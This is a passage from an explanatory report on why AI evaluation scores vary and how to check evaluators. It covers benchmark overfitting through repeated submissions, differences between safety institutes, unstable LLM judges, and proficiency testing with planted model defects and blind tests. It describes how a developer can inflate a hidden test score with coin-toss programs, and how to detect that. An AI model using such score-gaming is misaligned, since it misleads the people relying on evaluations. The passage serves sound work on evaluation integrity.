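Repeated scores also help developers who never see a test case. A program could ignore what an X-ray shows, hash the pixels together with a number chosen by the developer, and answer "pneumonia" or "healthy" depending on whether the result is odd or even. Each answer is effectively a coin toss, but the program always gives the same answer for the same image.

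The developer submits 200 such programs, each with a different number, to a hospital with 200 test cases. By luck, some score 53% and others 47%. The developer reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50%, then combines all 200 into one model that gives the majority answer. The programs are now right on about 52.8% of these X-rays on average, and their small advantages add up when combined. The combined model will score about 79% on the hospital's test, but it will still be right only half the time on new patients.

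An enclave would correctly attest to that 79%. Few developers would cheat so crudely, but an honest developer can get a milder version of the same result. If it tries 50 small changes to a real model and keeps the ones that raise the hidden score, some of those changes will have raised it only by luck.

The obvious defence is to limit submissions. With ten coin-tossing programs instead of 200, the combined model would score only about 57%. The coordinator has to apply the limit to each developer, because a developer could easily avoid a limit on each model by renaming the model.

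The coordinator can also reveal less each time. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a method for machine learning competitions called the Ladder. A competitor sees a new score, rounded, only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise they see their previous best again. If a developer submitted 200 programs that answered by coin toss, only about six would be expected to set a new record, even without the margin, so the developer would learn very little about the rest. Blum and Hardt proved that the best score stays close to the truth even after very many submissions, but the error in their guarantee shrinks only with the cube root of the number of test cases, so the guarantee is weak for a hospital with 200 cases.

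Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in the same year. The organiser compares a model's score on the developer's training data with its score on the hidden data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, the organiser releases the hidden score with noise added, and allows only a limited number of such releases. In a simulation with random labels, which no model could predict, a model appeared about 63% accurate when the hidden data was reused in the ordinary way, and about 50% accurate, the correct figure, under the new method. The method may work less well across hospitals because it assumes that the training and hidden data come from the same population. If a hospital's patients are harder to diagnose, the scores will differ for that reason, and the developer will use up the releases without having overfitted.

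Evaluators can also hold some test cases back. MLCommons took its prompts for the double-blind pilot from a reserve set that no model had processed. A hospital could likewise reserve some of its X-rays for a final test, run after the developer has committed to the version it will sell.

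## Why two labs report different scores for the same model

Two labs can honestly test the same model on the same cases and still report different scores. In autumn 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open language model from Meta, on the same public benchmarks. They wanted to learn how joint testing works in practice for a new network of such institutes. All three used the same questions, so a population effect couldn't explain a gap between their scores.

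### Three institutes and one model

The US, UK and Singapore institutes tested the same model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems, and got scores of 96.4%, 94.8% and 89.9% respectively (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Each answer is a single number, and the score is the share of problems the model gets exactly right. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples first and let it reason in writing before it answered. The US and Singapore even used the same eight examples.

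The institutes then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and that they had set different limits on how many tokens the model could write. A program that expects "1250" may mark "$1,250" wrong, and a model that runs out of tokens while reasoning never gets to its answer. Once the institutes had aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, or about 83 more correct answers on the benchmark's 1,319 test questions.

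The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading. The model gets a short passage and a question about it, but some questions have no answer in the passage, and the model should say so instead of inventing one. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the model included):

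F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference answer is "1789" and the model replies "It happened in 1789", recall is 1 but precision is 1/4, so F1 is 0.4. The reply "1789" would score 1. Instructions to keep answers short can therefore raise the score without making the model better at reading.

This time the institutes wrote different prompts on purpose, to see how much it mattered.

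| Institute | Examples shown | Written reasoning | Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned to the benchmark | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |

The US score is closer to the best the model can do, while the UK score is closer to what someone gets from a plain request. Debugging wouldn't bring the scores together, because nobody had made a mistake.

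The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), published guidance on this problem in July 2026. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators always to mark answers in the same way, but to decide how far to standardise prompts according to what they want to learn. Evaluators who want to know what a model is capable of will learn little from a prompt that suits it badly. A coordinator that wants to compare hospitals should probably fix both the prompts and the marking, since otherwise it can't tell whether results differ because of the patients or the prompts.

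Joint debugging can also miss an error that every lab makes. The institutes looked for a fault because their scores disagreed. If all three had set the token limit too low, they would have agreed on a score that was too low, and probably nobody would have checked. They discussed registering their methods before testing, which would help. Joint debugging is also harder for hospitals, because they can't send each other transcripts that contain patients' records.

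### Repeatability and reproducibility

Measurement laboratories have standard terms for these differences. ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, distinguishes two conditions. Under repeatability conditions, one lab measures identical items several times with the same method, staff and equipment, within a short time. Under reproducibility conditions, different labs measure identical items with the same method, but with their own staff and equipment. The variances, which are squared standard deviations, add up:

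reproducibility variance = between-lab variance + repeatability variance

or, in symbols, σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r². The between-lab variance σ_L² shows how much the lab effect differs from one lab to another.

The first three GSM8K scores have a mean of 93.7 and differ from it by 2.7, 1.1 and −3.8 points. The squares of these differences add up to 22.9. Dividing that sum by 2, one less than the number of labs, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. With Singapore's corrected score, the standard deviation falls to 0.9. For SQuAD2.0, it is 4.7.

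The US and UK reported uncertainties of 0.5 and 0.6 points for their GSM8K scores. Neither defines its figure, but both match the standard error for a test of 1,319 questions. Much of that error comes from the choice of questions, which was the same for every lab. Rerunning the model on the same questions should therefore change the score by less than half a point or so. Even if the repeatability standard deviation were 0.55 points, its variance would be only 0.3, out of a total of 11.5 before the fix. The labs' methods account for about 97% of the variance, and none of the published uncertainties includes it.

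By ISO 5725's rule of thumb, two labs' single results should differ by less than 2.8σ_R in about 95% of cases. That limit would be more than 9 points before the fix and about 2.4 after it. But three labs are too few to estimate σ_R well. If lab effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval around the original estimate of 3.4 points runs from 1.8 to 21. The SQuAD2.0 figure also isn't strictly a measure of reproducibility, because the institutes didn't use the same method.

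After the fix, the UK's GSM8K score was still 1.6 points below the US score, while Singapore's was only 0.2 points below. This may be because the UK had used its own worked examples.

### Reruns at a single lab

Repeatability was good in the pilot because each maths problem had one right answer and the model wrote one reply. It can be much worse for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) ran the same agent 23 times, changing nothing between runs, on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of tool use. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

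The agent took different steps each time, and the grading changed too. For each task, a language model wrote a new list of things a good answer should contain and then judged the agent's work against it, so an agent could do exactly the same thing twice and pass only once.

The standard deviation across the 23 runs is 5.4 points, which is surprisingly large. If every task were an independent draw with a 69.4% chance of success, it would be 4.7 points. It should be even lower in practice, because some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible, so their results rarely change. The higher value suggests that something shifted the results of many tasks at once, such as a stricter judge in some runs, but 23 runs are too few to be sure.

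A lab can reduce this kind of error by averaging several runs. The mean of four runs would have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, half that of a single run. Averaging does not correct an error that repeats in every run, such as one caused by a token limit that is too low.

### When a model marks the answers

Labs often use language models as judges because paying people to read thousands of answers is expensive. Two labs with different judges can report different scores even if they are grading identical answers.

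*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores vary between judge models, and when one judge repeats its work, on a benchmark of German public-sector tasks. Three judge models marked the same 200 answers on each of several measures, using a scale from 0 to 1, and one of them also marked a sample of answers ten times. The standard deviation for a single answer was about 0.05 when the same judge repeated its work and 0.10 to 0.22 between different judges, or two to four times as large. Part of the difference between judges came from strictness. GPT-4o Mini tended to mark an answer as unfaithful to its source unless the source stated the point explicitly, whereas Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences.

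A model's total score can stay stable while individual verdicts change. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge which of two models gave the better answer to each of 500 prompts, keeping the answers fixed. Three identical runs gave one of the models total scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. But between pairs of runs, an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome, for example from a win to a tie. These changes mostly cancelled out in the total. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge instead moved the total by 0.2 points but changed 38.3% of the outcomes. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the total fell by about 4 points. Yorke ran those two judges only once each, with somewhat different code, so the judge model may not be the only cause of these differences.

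If unstable verdicts cancel out, a buyer who wants only an overall score can still use it, but a hospital can't rely on those verdicts to learn which patients the model failed.

The AI safety institutes compared two judge models with human annotators in their third joint exercise, held in 2025. Agents faced 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages, and the judges and humans marked whether the agents had behaved safely. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, gives averages of about 23% and 28%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but both were stricter for Mandarin Chinese. When an agent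 started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed it for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished.

Human marking also varies. Seah and colleagues found that annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the same behaviour was harmful, and that some chose "not applicable" more readily than others.

The hacking tasks in the same exercise revealed another source of error. The agents worked inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and ran into bugs in those machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. UK AISI notes that the tasks were still solvable in other ways, so the bugs didn't cause all of these failures, but they may have lowered the scores. A second lab that had fixed the bugs might have reported a higher score for the same agent.

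### Why private data hide the lab effect

Hospitals that each test a model on their own patients can't trace a gap to their methods as the institutes did in the pilot.

Suppose hospital A tests the pneumonia model on 400 of its own X-rays and reports 92%. Hospital B tests it on 400 of its own and reports 84%. The model's average performance is the same in both cases, so it drops out of the difference:

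8 points = difference in population effects + difference in lab effects + difference in sampling errors

Sampling error is the easiest to deal with. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 8. But the hospitals can't tell how much of the rest comes from the patients and how much from the labs. The model may really be 8 points worse on B's patients, in which case B should hesitate to buy it. Or the patients may be equally hard to diagnose, and B may have mislabelled some X-rays, in which case B should correct its labels. The patients could even account for 12 points, with a lab effect of 4 in the opposite direction. All three explanations fit the two scores equally well, so statisticians say the population effect and the lab effect are confounded.

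Testing more X-rays reduces only the sampling error, and rerunning the test changes neither effect. Adding a third hospital doesn't help separate the two effects, because it introduces two more unknowns with only one new score.

The 2025 joint exercise had a version of this problem, even though its tasks were translations of the same originals. Singapore ran the main tests, but each institute marked the results in its own languages. The better agent handled about 33% to 57% of tasks safely, depending on the language. The agent may be less safe in some languages, but some annotators may also have been stricter than others. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that subjective marking could explain some of the variation. For English, annotators from Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's marks, which allowed a comparison of annotators on the same material.

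A single lab that could test the model on everyone's data would use the same methods throughout. Dalerci and colleagues did something similar, running 39 models on both public datasets and their own private ones. Adding the private data moved 12 models by at least five places in the ranking for summarising documents. Differences between labs can't explain those moves, but chance may explain some of them, since one of the private sets had only 40 documents. Hospitals usually can't pool their records like this, so they need another method.

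### Giving every lab some of the same cases

The most direct solution is for each hospital to test the model on a shared set of X-rays as well as its own. Suppose the model scores 90% at A and 88% at B on the same 400 X-rays. Since the patients are the same, the difference in lab effects would be about 2 points. The other 6 points of the original 8-point gap would come from differences between the hospitals' patients and from chance.

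Shared cases are also an efficient way to measure a lab effect, because cases on which both hospitals get the same result don't add any noise. Only the disagreements matter. Say the hospitals' results differ on 16 of the X-rays, with the model right 12 times at A and four times at B. The standard error of the gap is then roughly

√(number of disagreements) / number of cases = √16 / 400 = 1 percentage point

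With two separate sets of 400 X-rays, it would be 2.2 points. The estimate of 6 points for the patients is less precise because it also includes the sampling error of the private tests. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points.

The calculation assumes that each hospital's lab effect is the same on the shared X-rays as on its own, which can easily be false. Suppose A's score is too high because its staff discard blurred images. If the shared set contains no blurred images, A has nothing to discard, and the comparison will show no lab effect. The organisers should make the shared set as varied as the hospitals' own data, including poor-quality images.

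If the shared X-rays arrive already labeled, the comparison can't show whether B labels its own patients' X-rays badly. B's staff have to label the shared X-rays themselves, without seeing anyone else's labels. Even then, they may label more carefully when they know other hospitals will see the same cases.

A mistake that both labs make won't show up in the comparison, so finding it requires checking each lab's result against a trusted value. Shared cases are also more likely to leak because every participating lab has a copy, so the coordinator has to replace them from time to time.

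### Giving every lab the same reference model

Some hospitals may be unable to use outside images, or have equipment so unusual that a shared set wouldn't resemble their own data. These hospitals can instead run a second, well-understood model on their own X-rays. This would add little work, because MedPerf already has each site run a reference model to check its setup.

Suppose the reference model scores 85% at A and 83% at B. If earlier studies have shown that it is equally accurate on both kinds of patient, the 2-point gap must be a lab effect, apart from chance. The other 6 points of the new model's 8-point gap then come from the patients. This assumes that the reference model's population effects are known and that the hospital's methods affect both models equally.

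The first assumption will often fail, because patients who are hard for one model to diagnose are usually hard for another. Without it, the hospitals can't separate the two effects, but they can still subtract one model's score from the other's. The new model beats the reference model by 7 points at A and by 1 point at B. If the lab effect is the same for both models, it cancels out of each difference. The new model is therefore hardly better than the reference model on B's patients, which may be all a hospital needs to know if it already uses the reference model.

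### When two institutes ran each other's tests

A June 2026 experiment by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea lets us check these assumptions on real data. The two institutes belong to the network but ran this project separately from its joint exercises. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, count three published joint exercises by the full network: the 2024 pilot, a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and the 2025 exercise on agents. NAAIMES's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the language test.

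*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) tested whether agents could do office tasks without revealing sensitive information. Each of the two institutes contributed six scenarios and built its own testing software. Both then ran all 12 scenarios on the same three models, ten times each, with the same judge model and marking criteria. For two of the models, the table gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and safely.

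| Model and testing software | Singapore's scenarios | Korea's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Model B, Singapore's software | 58.3% | 36.4% |
| Model B, Korea's software | 35.0% | 31.7% |
| Model A, Singapore's software | 16.7% | 21.4% |
| Model A, Korea's software | 15.0% | 20.0% |

If the scenarios had been private, Singapore would have reported 58.3% for model B and Korea 31.7%, a gap of 26.6 points with no explanation. If the institutes had shared only Singapore's scenarios, they would have found a lab effect of 23.3 points (58.3 − 35.0) and attributed the remaining 3.3 to the scenarios. If they had shared only Korea's, they would have found a lab effect of 4.7 points and attributed 21.9 to the scenarios. The two comparisons lead to opposite conclusions about why the scores differ.

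Chance may partly explain the difference between 23.3 and 4.7, since each percentage comes from only 55 to 60 runs. If the runs were independent, that difference would have a standard error of about 12.5 points. The results therefore don't prove that the lab effect depends on the scenarios, but they show that a small shared set can give a badly misleading answer.

Using model A as a reference model would not have revealed the problem either. The two institutes' results for model A differed by less than 2 points on both sets of scenarios, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the two pipelines were practically equivalent and missed the 23-point gap for model B.

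Baek and colleagues don't identify the cause of that gap, but their detailed results narrow it down. On Singapore's scenarios, model B handled data safely in nearly every run at both institutes, but it completed the tasks correctly in 58.3% of runs with Singapore's software and 35.0% with Korea's. The gap is therefore in task completion. The pipelines differed in several ways that could affect this. In Singapore's, the agent talked directly to a simulated user, whereas in Korea's it had to call a tool to ask the user a question. The two also had different limits on the length of a run. To find out which of these differences matters, the institutes would have to change one at a time and rerun the tests.

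## Checking labs with test items whose answer is known

Comparing two labs can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. When Singapore's and Korea's software gave model B such different scores, either score could have been the better. Chemistry and clinical labs have long addressed this problem with proficiency testing, in which an outside organiser sends many labs the same sample and judges each lab's result against a value it treats as correct.

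### How a round works

Suppose an organiser, called the provider, wants to check how well 30 labs measure lead in drinking water. It prepares one large batch of water, checks that the lead is evenly mixed and that its concentration won't change in the post, and sends every lab a bottle. The labs report their measurements by a deadline without knowing the right answer. The provider scores the measurements and sends each lab its own score and everyone's results, identified by code numbers instead of names. *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) recommends two to ten such rounds a year.

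Under the protocol, a lab must use its everyday method, and it may average repeated measurements only if it does so for its customers. It can't correct or withdraw a result after sending it. If a lab mistypes a number, a customer would have received the same wrong number, so the rule seems justified, if harsh.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), usually known by its number, 17043, sets out what makes a proficiency-test provider competent and impartial. A companion standard, ISO 13528, covers the statistics. The international association of accreditation bodies, ILAC (2024), requires accredited labs to take part in proficiency tests or similar comparisons when suitable ones exist and the lab's own risk assessment shows a need. If a lab does badly, its accreditation body must check that the lab promptly fixed the cause. Each accreditation body must also decide how to treat labs that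 keep doing badly, but ILAC doesn't set a number of failures after which a lab loses its accreditation.

Buchta, De la Salle and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the scenes of EQA*, explain that when a poor result in external quality assessment (EQA) reveals a fault that could have affected patients, a clinical lab has to consider reviewing and amending the results it already gave to doctors. An AI evaluation lab that found a fault in its marking software would also need to recheck the scores it had already published.

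### Turning a result into a score

The most common score, z, compares a lab's error with the size of error that users can tolerate:

z = (*x* − *a*) / σ

Here *x* is the lab's result, *a* is the assigned value, which the provider treats as correct, and σ is the standard deviation that the provider allows. By convention, a z between −2 and 2 is acceptable. The lab gets a warning if z is between 2 and 3 in either direction, and has to act if it is 3 or more.

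If a lab's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, about one z-score in 20 will fall outside ±2 and about three in 1,000 outside ±3. A single warning is therefore weak evidence of a problem, since even this lab has a better than one-in-three chance of getting at least one warning over ten rounds. A lab whose results are one σ too high on average will still get an acceptable score in about 84% of rounds. Averaging its z-scores over nine rounds would probably reveal the bias, because this reduces the random part of the score to a third. Some providers plot each lab's past results for this reason.

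Thompson and colleagues advise providers to base σ on what customers need. Some providers instead use the spread of the labs' own results, so about 95% of labs pass every round, even if all of them are inaccurate.

The zeta score replaces σ with the uncertainty that the lab itself reports:

ζ = (*x* − *a*) / √(*u*(*x*)² + *u*(*a*)²)

where *u*(*x*) and *u*(*a*) are the standard uncertainties of the lab's result and the assigned value. The cut-offs are again 2 and 3. The Eₙ score has the same form but uses expanded uncertainties, *U*, which are normally twice as large:

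Eₙ = (*x* − *a*) / √(*U*(*x*)² + *U*(*a*)²)

An Eₙ of 1 or more in either direction is unacceptable. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment* points out that a bad zeta score can mean the result is wrong, the lab understated its uncertainty, or both. A good zeta score doesn't show that the lab is accurate enough to be useful, because a lab can pass by reporting a very large uncertainty.

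### Scoring the three institutes

The AI safety institutes' 2024 pilot had no pass mark, so it was not a proficiency test. Eurachem's *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* (2026) warns labs against treating studies with other purposes as a substitute for one. The pilot's scores still show how the calculation works.

Before the institutes aligned their methods, their scores on the GSM8K maths problems were 96.4% (US), 94.8% (UK) and 89.9% (Singapore). If the assigned value is the median, 94.8%, and users can tolerate a standard deviation of 2 points, the US gets a z-score of +0.8, the UK gets 0, and Singapore gets (89.9 − 94.8)/2 = −2.45, which is a warning. Singapore's corrected score of 96.2% would give +0.7. In a real proficiency test, the −2.45 would stay on Singapore's record, and the corrected score would be evidence that it had found and fixed the cause.

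The verdict depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation of 2 points. At 1.5 points, Singapore's z-score would be −3.3 and the lab would have to act. At 3.4 points, the standard deviation of the three scores, its z-score would be −1.4 and nobody would look for a fault. A buyer choosing between two models whose scores differ by 2 points would probably want the stricter limit.

Zeta gives a much worse score here. Suppose the UK was the reference lab, with its reported uncertainty of 0.6 points, and Singapore's claimed uncertainty included only the standard error from sampling questions, about 0.8 points. Zeta would be −4.9/√(0.8² + 0.6²) = −4.9, and Eₙ would be −2.45. Both are far beyond the cut-offs because Singapore's claimed uncertainty leaves out marking errors. If Singapore had claimed an uncertainty of 5 points, zeta would have been about −1 and Singapore would have passed.

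### Where the right answer comes from

The best assigned value is one the provider knows from how it made the test item. If it dissolves a weighed amount of lead in pure water, it can calculate the concentration without measuring it. The provider can also buy a certified reference material, ask one reference lab to measure the sample, or take the consensus of several expert labs.

The cheapest option, and the most common in chemistry, is to use the participants' consensus. Providers take the median or a robust mean, which gives less weight to results far from the rest. Singapore's low score pulls the ordinary mean of the three scores down to 93.7%, but the median would be the same even if Singapore had scored 50%. Thompson and colleagues report that consensus values have usually been very close to reliable reference values, but that record comes mostly from rounds with far more than three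 labs.

With three labs, the consensus is too uncertain to judge anyone. ISO 13528 recommends that the uncertainty of the assigned value stay below 0.3σ, which is 0.6 points in this example. The standard error of the mean of the three scores is 3.4/√3, or 1.96 points, and that of the median would normally be larger. A modified score, z′, allows for this uncertainty:

z′ = (*x* − *a*) / √(σ² + *u*(*a*)²)

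With *u*(*a*) = 1.96, Singapore's z′ is −1.75, so the warning disappears even though its software was faulty. Thompson and colleagues advise against z′ because it hides how poor the assigned value is. They would prefer to issue no scores in a case like this.

The consensus also moves when one lab changes its result. Singapore's correction raises the median to 96.2, which lowers the UK's z from 0 to −0.7 even though the UK's own result is unchanged.

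If labs' results have a standard deviation of about σ, the mean of *n* labs' results has a standard error of about σ/√*n*, so it takes at least 12 labs to bring the standard error below 0.3σ. Thompson and colleagues regard fewer than about 15 labs as too few. The international network of AI institutes has ten members, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which is too few by either standard even if every member took part.

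### When most labs make the same mistake

More labs won't help if they share a fault. Suppose the UK's program had misread answers in the same way as Singapore's, and the UK had scored 90.0%. The median would then be 90.0 and the US would get a z of +3.2, so the US would have to explain its result even though it was the only lab with the right one.

Thompson and colleagues say this is rare in chemistry except in small groups of labs that use the same method. AI evaluation labs may well be such a group, since there are few of them and they can easily share testing software or a judge model. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for how much shared faults reduce the value of extra auditors, which also works for labs:

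effective number of labs = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two labs' mistakes. With ρ = 0.5, ten labs are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth less than 2. They cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families carried only about two independent votes.

Having every lab write its own software would help, but perhaps less than one might hope, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

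A provider can sometimes detect the problem because the results form two clusters. If it has independent evidence about which cluster is right, it can use that cluster. Otherwise, Thompson and colleagues advise the provider to abandon the consensus and issue no scores for that round.

### What a provider could send to AI evaluation labs

Nobody knows the true accuracy of a real language model by construction, but a provider can build test items with known properties.

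The simplest test item is a fixed set of transcripts to mark. The provider could write replies to all 1,319 GSM8K questions, with exactly 1,200 of them right, and vary the format of the answers, using "$1,250" in some places and "1250" in others. Every lab should then report 91.0%. If a lab's marking program mishandles dollar signs, the lab will report a lower score, and the provider can tell that it is wrong without asking any other lab. The transcripts would have revealed the marking fault in the 2024 pilot, but not a token limit that was too low, because the labs would not have been running a model.

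Transcripts can also be used to test how well labs judge questions such as whether an agent behaved safely. Experts would have to set the correct verdicts, and ISO (2022) notes that the methods in its standard 13528 can apply to opinions of this kind. If labs grade on a scale from 1 to 5, the provider shouldn't calculate z scores from the grades, because the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. It can instead give each lab, say, 200 transcripts and count how many the lab put in the right category.

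Some transcripts won't have an agreed answer, so a provider may count an item only if at least 80% of participants agree on it. This protects labs from unfair marks, but it also removes cases like the one in the 2025 exercise where an agent started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question. A lab that does well on the remaining transcripts may still be unreliable on difficult ones.

Sending a model and a shared benchmark tests more of the lab's work, including its prompts, settings and software. A hash can confirm that every lab received the same model file, unless the labs reach the model through an API. This is easier than in chemistry, where a provider of water samples has to check that its bottles match. The benchmark should be new and secret, because with a public one a lab could look up other people's scores for the same model and adjust its settings until it matched them.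 Chemists have a similar problem with certified reference materials, which labs may recognise.

A model with planted defects tests whether a lab can find a problem it hasn't been told about. For example, the provider could alter the pneumonia model so that it answers "healthy" whenever the X-ray shows a pacemaker. Some of the models it sends should have no planted defect, because a lab could catch every defect by flagging every model. Ghanem and Al-Bander want audit reports to include the auditor's ability to detect faults and, if measured, its false alarm rate. The provider also needs many models to estimate a lab's detection rate precisely. If a lab finds eight of ten planted defects, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 44% to 97%.

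Planted defects may also differ from natural ones. When chemists add a pollutant to a material such as soil, it may bind more loosely than the same pollutant already there, so labs extract an unrealistically large share of it. Clinical labs call a test sample commutable if it behaves like a patient's specimen, and Buchta and colleagues warn that performance on non-commutable samples isn't directly comparable with performance on patients' specimens. Similarly, a planted defect that makes a model fail whenever it sees a pacemaker may be much easier to catch than a natural one that makes it slightly worse at reading X-rays of older women. Until someone compares how well labs detect the two kinds, a lab's success with planted defects is weak evidence that it finds natural ones.

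### Checking work on private data

A hospital could mark every transcript correctly and run a shared benchmark perfectly, yet still mislabel its own X-rays or leave out its blurred images. *Proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparisons* (ISO/IEC, 1997) cautions that a result is evidence of competence only at the time of the test and under its conditions.

An altered model can get closer to the private data, because the hospital can run it on its own patients. Suppose the coordinator sends two models without revealing how they are related. One is the pneumonia model, and the other is a copy that reverses about one answer in ten, chosen by hashing the image. If the original scores *p*, the copy should score about

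0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

If a hospital reports 92% for the original, the expected score for the altered version is 83.6%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on 400 cases. The coordinator can check this without seeing an X-ray. A hospital that ran the original twice by mistake, or invented both scores, would probably fail the check. But a hospital with wrong labels would pass, because they affect both scores and the relationship between the scores stays the same. The check also wouldn't detect a hospital that left out blurred images.

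Somebody has to look at the cases to check their labels. Some clinical schemes have labs send in their own work, such as stained slides or patient reports, for the provider to review. A hospital could do the same with 30 randomly chosen X-rays and their labels, if privacy law allows it. If a tenth of the hospital's labels are wrong, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 X-rays is mislabeled. The coordinator should choose the X-rays, since the hospital might otherwise send its best ones.

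### Labs that know they are being tested

Labs show their scores to customers and accreditation bodies. Thompson and colleagues say this pressures analysts to excel in the test instead of working as they normally do, and that test providers mostly can't detect when this happens. An AI evaluation lab could easily do the same by giving the test to its best engineer, reading every transcript by hand, or reporting the average of four agent runs when its customers get only one.

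In a blind test, the lab receives a sample that appears to come from an ordinary customer. *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985) describes a blind test that the US Centers for Disease Control ran on 13 labs serving 262 methadone clinics. The clinics submitted the prepared urine samples as if they came from patients. The labs' miss rates on samples containing cocaine ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers concluded that labs took more care with samples they knew to be tests. The study is four decades old and covers one kind of lab, so it is good evidence that the effect exists but weak evidence of its size today.

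Blind testing can work on a large scale. Between 2015 and 2018, the Houston Forensic Science Center mixed 973 made-up samples into its normal work (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2020, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Staff completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests. The center created the samples itself, which made them easier to disguise. An outside provider would need the help of real customers, such as the methadone clinics.

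An evaluation lab like Apollo would be difficult to test this way because it spends months inside one company and would notice if the company or its model were fake. A hospital network is a much better candidate. In the FeTS challenge, each hospital received 41 models to run, so one more would hardly have stood out and would have added only about two hours of computing per 100 patients. The coordinator could tell hospitals when they join that some models will be tests, without revealing which.

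The "double-blind" pilot that Isaac and colleagues describe is something else, because it didn't test the evaluator's competence.

### Labs that share their answers

A lab that is unsure of its result may be tempted to ask another lab what it found. Doing so makes the first lab's score meaningless and can also distort the consensus, because a copied mistake counts twice.

US law forbids clinical labs to send proficiency samples to another lab for analysis, and regulations forbid them to discuss their results with each other before the deadline. For many years, regulators had to revoke a lab's certificate for at least a year if it intentionally sent samples away. In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld the penalties against Wade Pediatrics, an Oklahoma clinic that had sent its samples to another lab. Congress gave regulators more discretion in 2012. Labs have to treat proficiency samples like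 patients' samples, and some had forwarded them only because they routinely sent certain patients' samples elsewhere for a second test. An AI scheme would need to decide in advance, for example, whether a lab that normally hires outside annotators may use them for the test.

Providers can also make copying useless. Thompson and colleagues suggest announcing that a round may contain more than one test material, so that labs can't safely compare results. This is easy to do with AI, since each lab could receive a different mixture of right and wrong transcripts, or a model with a different planted defect. A lab that reported a defect present only in another lab's model would reveal that it had copied.

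The institutes' joint debugging in 2024 would have broken these rules if they had done it before recording their first scores. Once the scores are recorded, comparing logs and code is probably the most useful thing labs can do with their results. A network should therefore collect every lab's answer before letting the labs talk to each other.

### Proficiency testing for AI in late 2026

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose proficiency testing for people who evaluate AI. An accredited body would run the tests in line with ISO/IEC 17043. Where possible, it would hide some of them in evaluators' routine work to check whether people who do well on open tests are equally careful the rest of the time. The proposal is mainly about certifying individuals, so a network would also have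 to test whole labs, including their software and how they prepare data.

Kalkar and colleagues write that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. They also point out that an evaluator can correctly apply a bad method. For example, a lab might mark a benchmark of medical exam questions perfectly, but the benchmark might still be a poor guide to how safely a model advises patients. They propose that separate institutions study whether methods work and supply shared testing materials.

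Nobody seems to have published a pilot of proficiency testing for AI evaluation labs. The closest work is the institutes' joint testing. In the UK, the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards, has set up a Centre for AI Measurement. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, reports that it was asking for evidence until 9 October to help decide which testing problems to work on first.

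ISO/IEC recognises that a new field may lack valid methods, suitable test items or enough labs. It suggests starting with an unscored trial round, or a comparison between two or three labs in which the most accurate one mentors the others. Hospitals could begin with a trial round now, using a set of transcripts with known answers and one altered model.

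## Finding careless or invented results from a site

A hospital that does well in a proficiency test can still send in a careless score a month later. It could also invent a score in seconds, whereas running a set of models on its patients' data can take days. Clinical trials have had the same problem for decades. In a large trial, dozens of hospitals treat patients and report to a sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, which rarely sees a patient. Sponsors therefore send people to inspect the hospitals' records and look for strange patterns in the data.

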